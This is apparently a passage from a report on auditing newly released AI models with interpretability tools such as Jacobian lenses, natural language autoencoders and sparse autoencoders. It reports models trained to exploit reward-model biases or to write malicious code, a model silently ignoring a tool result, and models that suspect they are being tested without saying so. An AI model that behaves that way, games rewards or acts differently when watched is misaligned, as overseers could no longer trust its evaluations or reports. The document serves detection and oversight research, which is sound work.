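| October | Gemini 4 Argon (13) | Mistral Large 4 preview (7), the open version of Meta's formerly closed Muse Spark (15), Kimi K3.1 Pro (23) |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (9), Gemini 4 Carbon (10), GPT-6.2 Astra (17), Gemini 4 Neon (18) | Inkling 2 Mini (20) |

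Labs are releasing models more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 24 flagship releases from seven labs in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The Indian newspaper *Amar Ujala* counted 44 closed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November, or about one a week. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight closed models in ten days.

Not every new model needs a full audit. *Asharq Al-Awsat* reported in September that the time between entirely new flagships had hardly changed at Anthropic or OpenAI, even though Anthropic had gone from releasing a flagship every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days. This was because many releases were cheaper or more specialised variants of an existing model. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and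 biology, according to TecAdmin. An auditor short of time should start with the entirely new models and give the variants a shorter check.

The size of open models is another problem. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and Mistral published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) and Mistral Large 4 (about 1 trillion) in the same week. Apart from Goodfire's two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, the public dictionaries described so far are for models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

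### The Jacobian lens

Neuronpedia, which already hosted dictionaries, added two newer tools in 2026: natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May and the Jacobian lens in July. Researchers at Anthropic developed both. Each must be made separately for every model, but making a lens takes far less text than making a dictionary.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say, either next or later on. To make one, they take a token's state h at some layer and calculate how a small change in it would affect the final layer's state, at that token and at later ones. They average this over many texts:

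J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a new activation, an auditor multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's usual output step, in which W_U converts a state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Leaving out J gives the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer represents things the same way as the last one. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, using an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared with the logit lens only after layer 26. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, so the model was using that direction.

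The lens has also picked up signs of planted misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Anthropic knew these models were misaligned, so the researchers could recognise the relevant words. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out of a long list.

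The J-lens covers less than a dictionary. It only has directions for single tokens, so it handles a concept like "flattering people with prestigious jobs" badly. Its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers, and it can miss anything the model represents but is unlikely to put into words. On small GPT-2 models, it recovered the next token less often than the logit lens. This is weak evidence against the J-lens because it also covers words the model might say later. Still, an auditor should test it on known examples before relying on it.

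The main advantage of the Jacobian lens is that it is quick to fit. Anthropic fitted its lenses on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but about 100 texts are enough for a usable lens, according to the documentation for its code, *jacobian-lens*. Those 100 texts contain roughly 13,000 tokens, while the dictionaries described earlier needed hundreds of millions or more. Neuronpedia added lenses for ten more models in the week of the launch and offers ready-made ones for 36 models, up to a 70B Llama.

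The most striking case is Inkling, an open-weight model with about 950 billion parameters from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It came out in the week before 19 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Chinese Kimi K3 outshines Fable, OpenAI's Codex hardware, and Perplexity returns*. Outsiders published a lens for it, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, on a page that includes a screenshot from 17 July. They fitted the lens on 250 texts in 18.6 hours, using two servers with eight H200 GPUs each. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $1,200, and 100 texts would have cost less than $500. Lenses fitted on each half of the texts were nearly identical, so more text would probably have changed little. An auditor can conclude from this that the lens is stable, but not that its words correctly describe what Inkling represents.

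### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA describes activations in sentences, so it can express ideas that have no single word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model, one to write descriptions and one to rebuild activations from them. If z is the description of an activation h, training rewards the writer with

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. Before this, both copies learn from summaries written by Claude, since without that step the descriptions can turn into gibberish.

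Because the NLA is made from the target model, a new model needs a new NLA. The main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about $1,700 at the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier. A one-layer SAE for the same model would cost about $100. The team reports that NLAs carry over well between fine-tuned versions of one model, but didn't study this carefully. Outsiders can train small NLAs. Andy Xu trained one for a 1.5B Qwen model, and Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts, though not for reproducing more complex results.

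NLAs also produce false claims. In tests on ordinary text, their descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details such as names or quotations. A description might correctly identify the theme as Korean historical records but cite a book that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so an auditor should read the descriptions for a run of tokens and look for the claims they share.

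The choice of layer can decide whether an audit succeeds. On a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the text produced by an NLA from just before the middle of the model often mentioned reward-model bias. Text from NLAs two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. An SAE from the same early layer as the successful NLA, trained on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the planted biases, but none for reward-model bias. If an auditor can examine only one layer, finding nothing there is weak evidence about the others.

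An auditor can also combine the two kinds of tool. Lin and Chanin gave an NLA the directions of SAE features and sometimes got reasonable labels. They don't know why this works, but it could produce first labels for a new dictionary with little effort.

### If the open model already has a suite

One person can do a basic audit of a model that has public interpretability tools in about a week. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has dictionaries for its instruct version and an NLA that anyone can use online.

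On the first day, the auditor should check that the dictionaries match the exact version of the model, measure their error on some relevant chats, and start questioning the model. The questioning can begin with prefilling and text completion, since these did better than SAEs in AuditBench. Over the next two days, the auditor can run varied prompts through the dictionaries, compare the instruct model with the base model, and read the snippets for the features that changed most. In the last two days, the auditor can test the few strongest suspicions with new examples, counterfactual prompts and suppression.

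The dictionary can also be more useful at the end of an investigation than at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the mismatch. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. To check this separately, the team traced the computation through SAE features and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem.

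If the new model is a fine-tuned version of one that already has a suite, the auditor can follow the same plan after measuring how well the old dictionaries fit the new model. If they fit poorly, a little more training may fix them.

### If the open model is new and has no suite

Without a suite, the auditor has to decide which tool is worth making. The times below are rough estimates for one person with enough GPUs and a running model of up to about 70 billion parameters.

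| Tool | What it needs | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Two contrasting sets of prompts | An hour or two | Includes every difference between the two sets |
| Linear probe | A few hundred labelled examples | Half a day | Detects only what the auditor chose |
| Jacobian lens | About 100 ordinary texts | Up to a day | Single words only |
| One-layer SAE | Hundreds of millions of tokens | Two to four days | One layer, no labels |
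| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | Two to four days | May guess from the question |
| NLA | Summaries and a long training run | About a week | Makes up details |

An auditor who already suspects something should start with a steering vector or a probe. Suppose the worry is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. The auditor can write prompts that say the model is undergoing a test, write matching prompts that don't, and subtract the average activations:

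v = average h (test) − average h (no test)

Subtracting a multiple of v while the model runs should weaken its representation of being tested. If the model then misbehaves, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on that representation. The auditor should also subtract random vectors of the same size as a control. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing such representations from a model could bring out harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden.

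An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a specific problem needs a tool that can suggest what to investigate. The J-lens requires the fewest resources of these tools, so it is a natural place to start. An activation oracle is more flexible because the auditor can ask it any question, but the question can give away the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model represents the user as Russian and it answers yes, the answer may only be a guess. The same claim is better evidence when it comes from an NLA, because nobody prompted it about nationality.

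Training a one-layer SAE makes sense if the auditor expects to return to the model, or if others will use the SAE. Unlike the J-lens, it can represent things the model isn't about to output. But labelling and checking a new dictionary will often take more time than it saves in a single audit of a model that may have a successor in ten weeks. An auditor who can also run several older models could reuse labels through the reference atlas.

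A reasonable plan is to question the model and fit a J-lens in the first two days, then spend two days testing the resulting hypotheses with probes and steering. If the results look promising, the auditor can train an SAE at the layer where the probe worked best. The whole plan takes one to two weeks.

For the largest models, the main obstacle is memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so running it over a billion tokens takes less arithmetic than running Llama 3.3 70B. But even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 800 gigabytes. The auditor would need a server with eight H200s, at about $32 an hour, plus software that can read the model's activations. A small group could afford a J-lens or a probe at that price, but mistakes with a full suite would be expensive.

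### If the model is closed

An auditor can do a useful first check of a closed model in two or three days by comparing it with its predecessor. The auditor keeps a fixed set of prompts, runs it on each new version, and saves every reply. It is best to do this while the old version is still available, in case a difference raises new questions to ask both versions. The auditor can't control some settings. TecAdmin reports that users can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 and should leave out the settings that control randomness, so the auditor has to run each prompt several times.

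This can put a limit on how common a behaviour is. If it never appears in n independent replies, its true rate on that kind of prompt is probably below

3/n

with 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 replies, that is one in 1,000. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens of output, 3,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each cost $120. But the limit applies only to the kinds of prompt in the set, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

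Auditors can partly guard against that problem by making tests look less like tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. In every evaluation, signs that the model suspected a test became rarer or stayed about as common. Outsiders can't measure those signs in a closed model, but they can run both versions of a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

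### Reading a closed model's text through an open one

An auditor could also run a closed model's replies through an open model that has a dictionary, such as Gemma 3 27B. For each feature j, the auditor would compute

Δ = (average strength of j on the new version's replies) − (average strength on the old version's)

and read the replies on which the features with the largest differences are active. Running 3,000 replies from each version through Gemma would take about ten minutes on one H100. This might reveal that the new version gives more legal warnings or agrees with users more often, even if the auditor hadn't thought to look for that. It amounts to a way of sorting text, and suits the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues consider a strength of SAEs. A language model that reads samples of both sets might find the same differences with less work, so the auditor should try that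 too.

As with Gemini's answers, the method can't show why the closed model wrote something. If two closed models refuse a request in the same words, one because it considers the request harmful and the other because it suspects a test, Gemma's activations will be identical.

The missing information can be important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed such signs, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its text. An outsider with only the replies would have found no sign of suspicion in those seven evaluations, with or without Gemma.

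These percentages only roughly measure what the model believed. The team checked 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. This method flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4 percent), both about designing evaluations. But mentions of a test became more common when the researchers steered the model towards suspecting one and less common when they steered it away, so the NLA was probably detecting something real.

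### Ways to get deeper access

For open models, hosted services already provide some access to activations. Lin and Chanin describe a free NLA service for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. The default is enough to study a few suspicious passages but not to scan thousands of conversations.

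A developer could offer something similar for a closed model without handing over its activations. It could fit a J-lens itself and return the top few words for each token along with the reply. Checking for a fixed list of words takes little compute, since it needs only one dot product per word at each token and layer. The auditor would see some of what the model represented but did not output, without learning the model's size. But the auditor would have to trust the developer's lens, and the developer would still need to vet users, as it would for access to features.

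Outside evaluators could do more if they worked inside the company, as Anthropic's own audit of Opus 4.6 illustrates. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker early on. This led the team to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. An outside evaluator would need both activations and training data to do the same, and early access to the chat model alone provides neither.

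Laws and codes that let outsiders evaluate a model don't necessarily give them access to its activations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators access to their riskiest models after release, including the models' written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can provide all of that through an ordinary API, so evaluators who rely on this commitment can't count on getting activations. The frontier AI bills that members of the US Congress proposed in late 2026 raise the same issue. To make dictionaries, probes and lenses usable, a law would have to explicitly include activations or let evaluators run their own code on the developer's machines.

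### Should every open model come with a dictionary?

The main argument for a developer releasing a suite is timing, because the developer has the model before anyone else and can train dictionaries while it prepares the launch. Google did this with Gemma 2 2B, which came out on the same day as Gemma Scope. The developer also has the original training text, and the compute for a suite like Qwen-Scope costs only about $1,300 by the earlier estimate. If the suite came out with the model, auditors could start on the first day with shared feature numbers, and anyone who later fine-tuned the model would have a dictionary to start from.

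Requiring companies to release a dictionary is harder to justify. In tests so far, dictionaries have added little to careful questioning, so a regulator would be imposing a burden for an uncertain benefit. A quality standard would also be hard to enforce, because partly random dictionaries can score almost as well as real ones on common tests. A company could meet the requirement with a cheap dictionary for an uninformative layer. The rule might also soon be out of date, since two new kinds of tool appeared within about two months of each other in 2026. And a small lab that faced extra duties for publishing its weights might decide to keep its model closed, which would leave auditors with much less to work with.

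Open weights also let outsiders train their own dictionaries, so it would make more sense to ask developers for things that outsiders can't produce, such as a sample of the training text, the base version of the model, and an account of how later training changed it. These would help with probes, lenses and NLAs as well as dictionaries. A developer that wants to do more could add an SAE for one or two middle layers and a J-lens at launch, then publish a fuller suite if people use them.
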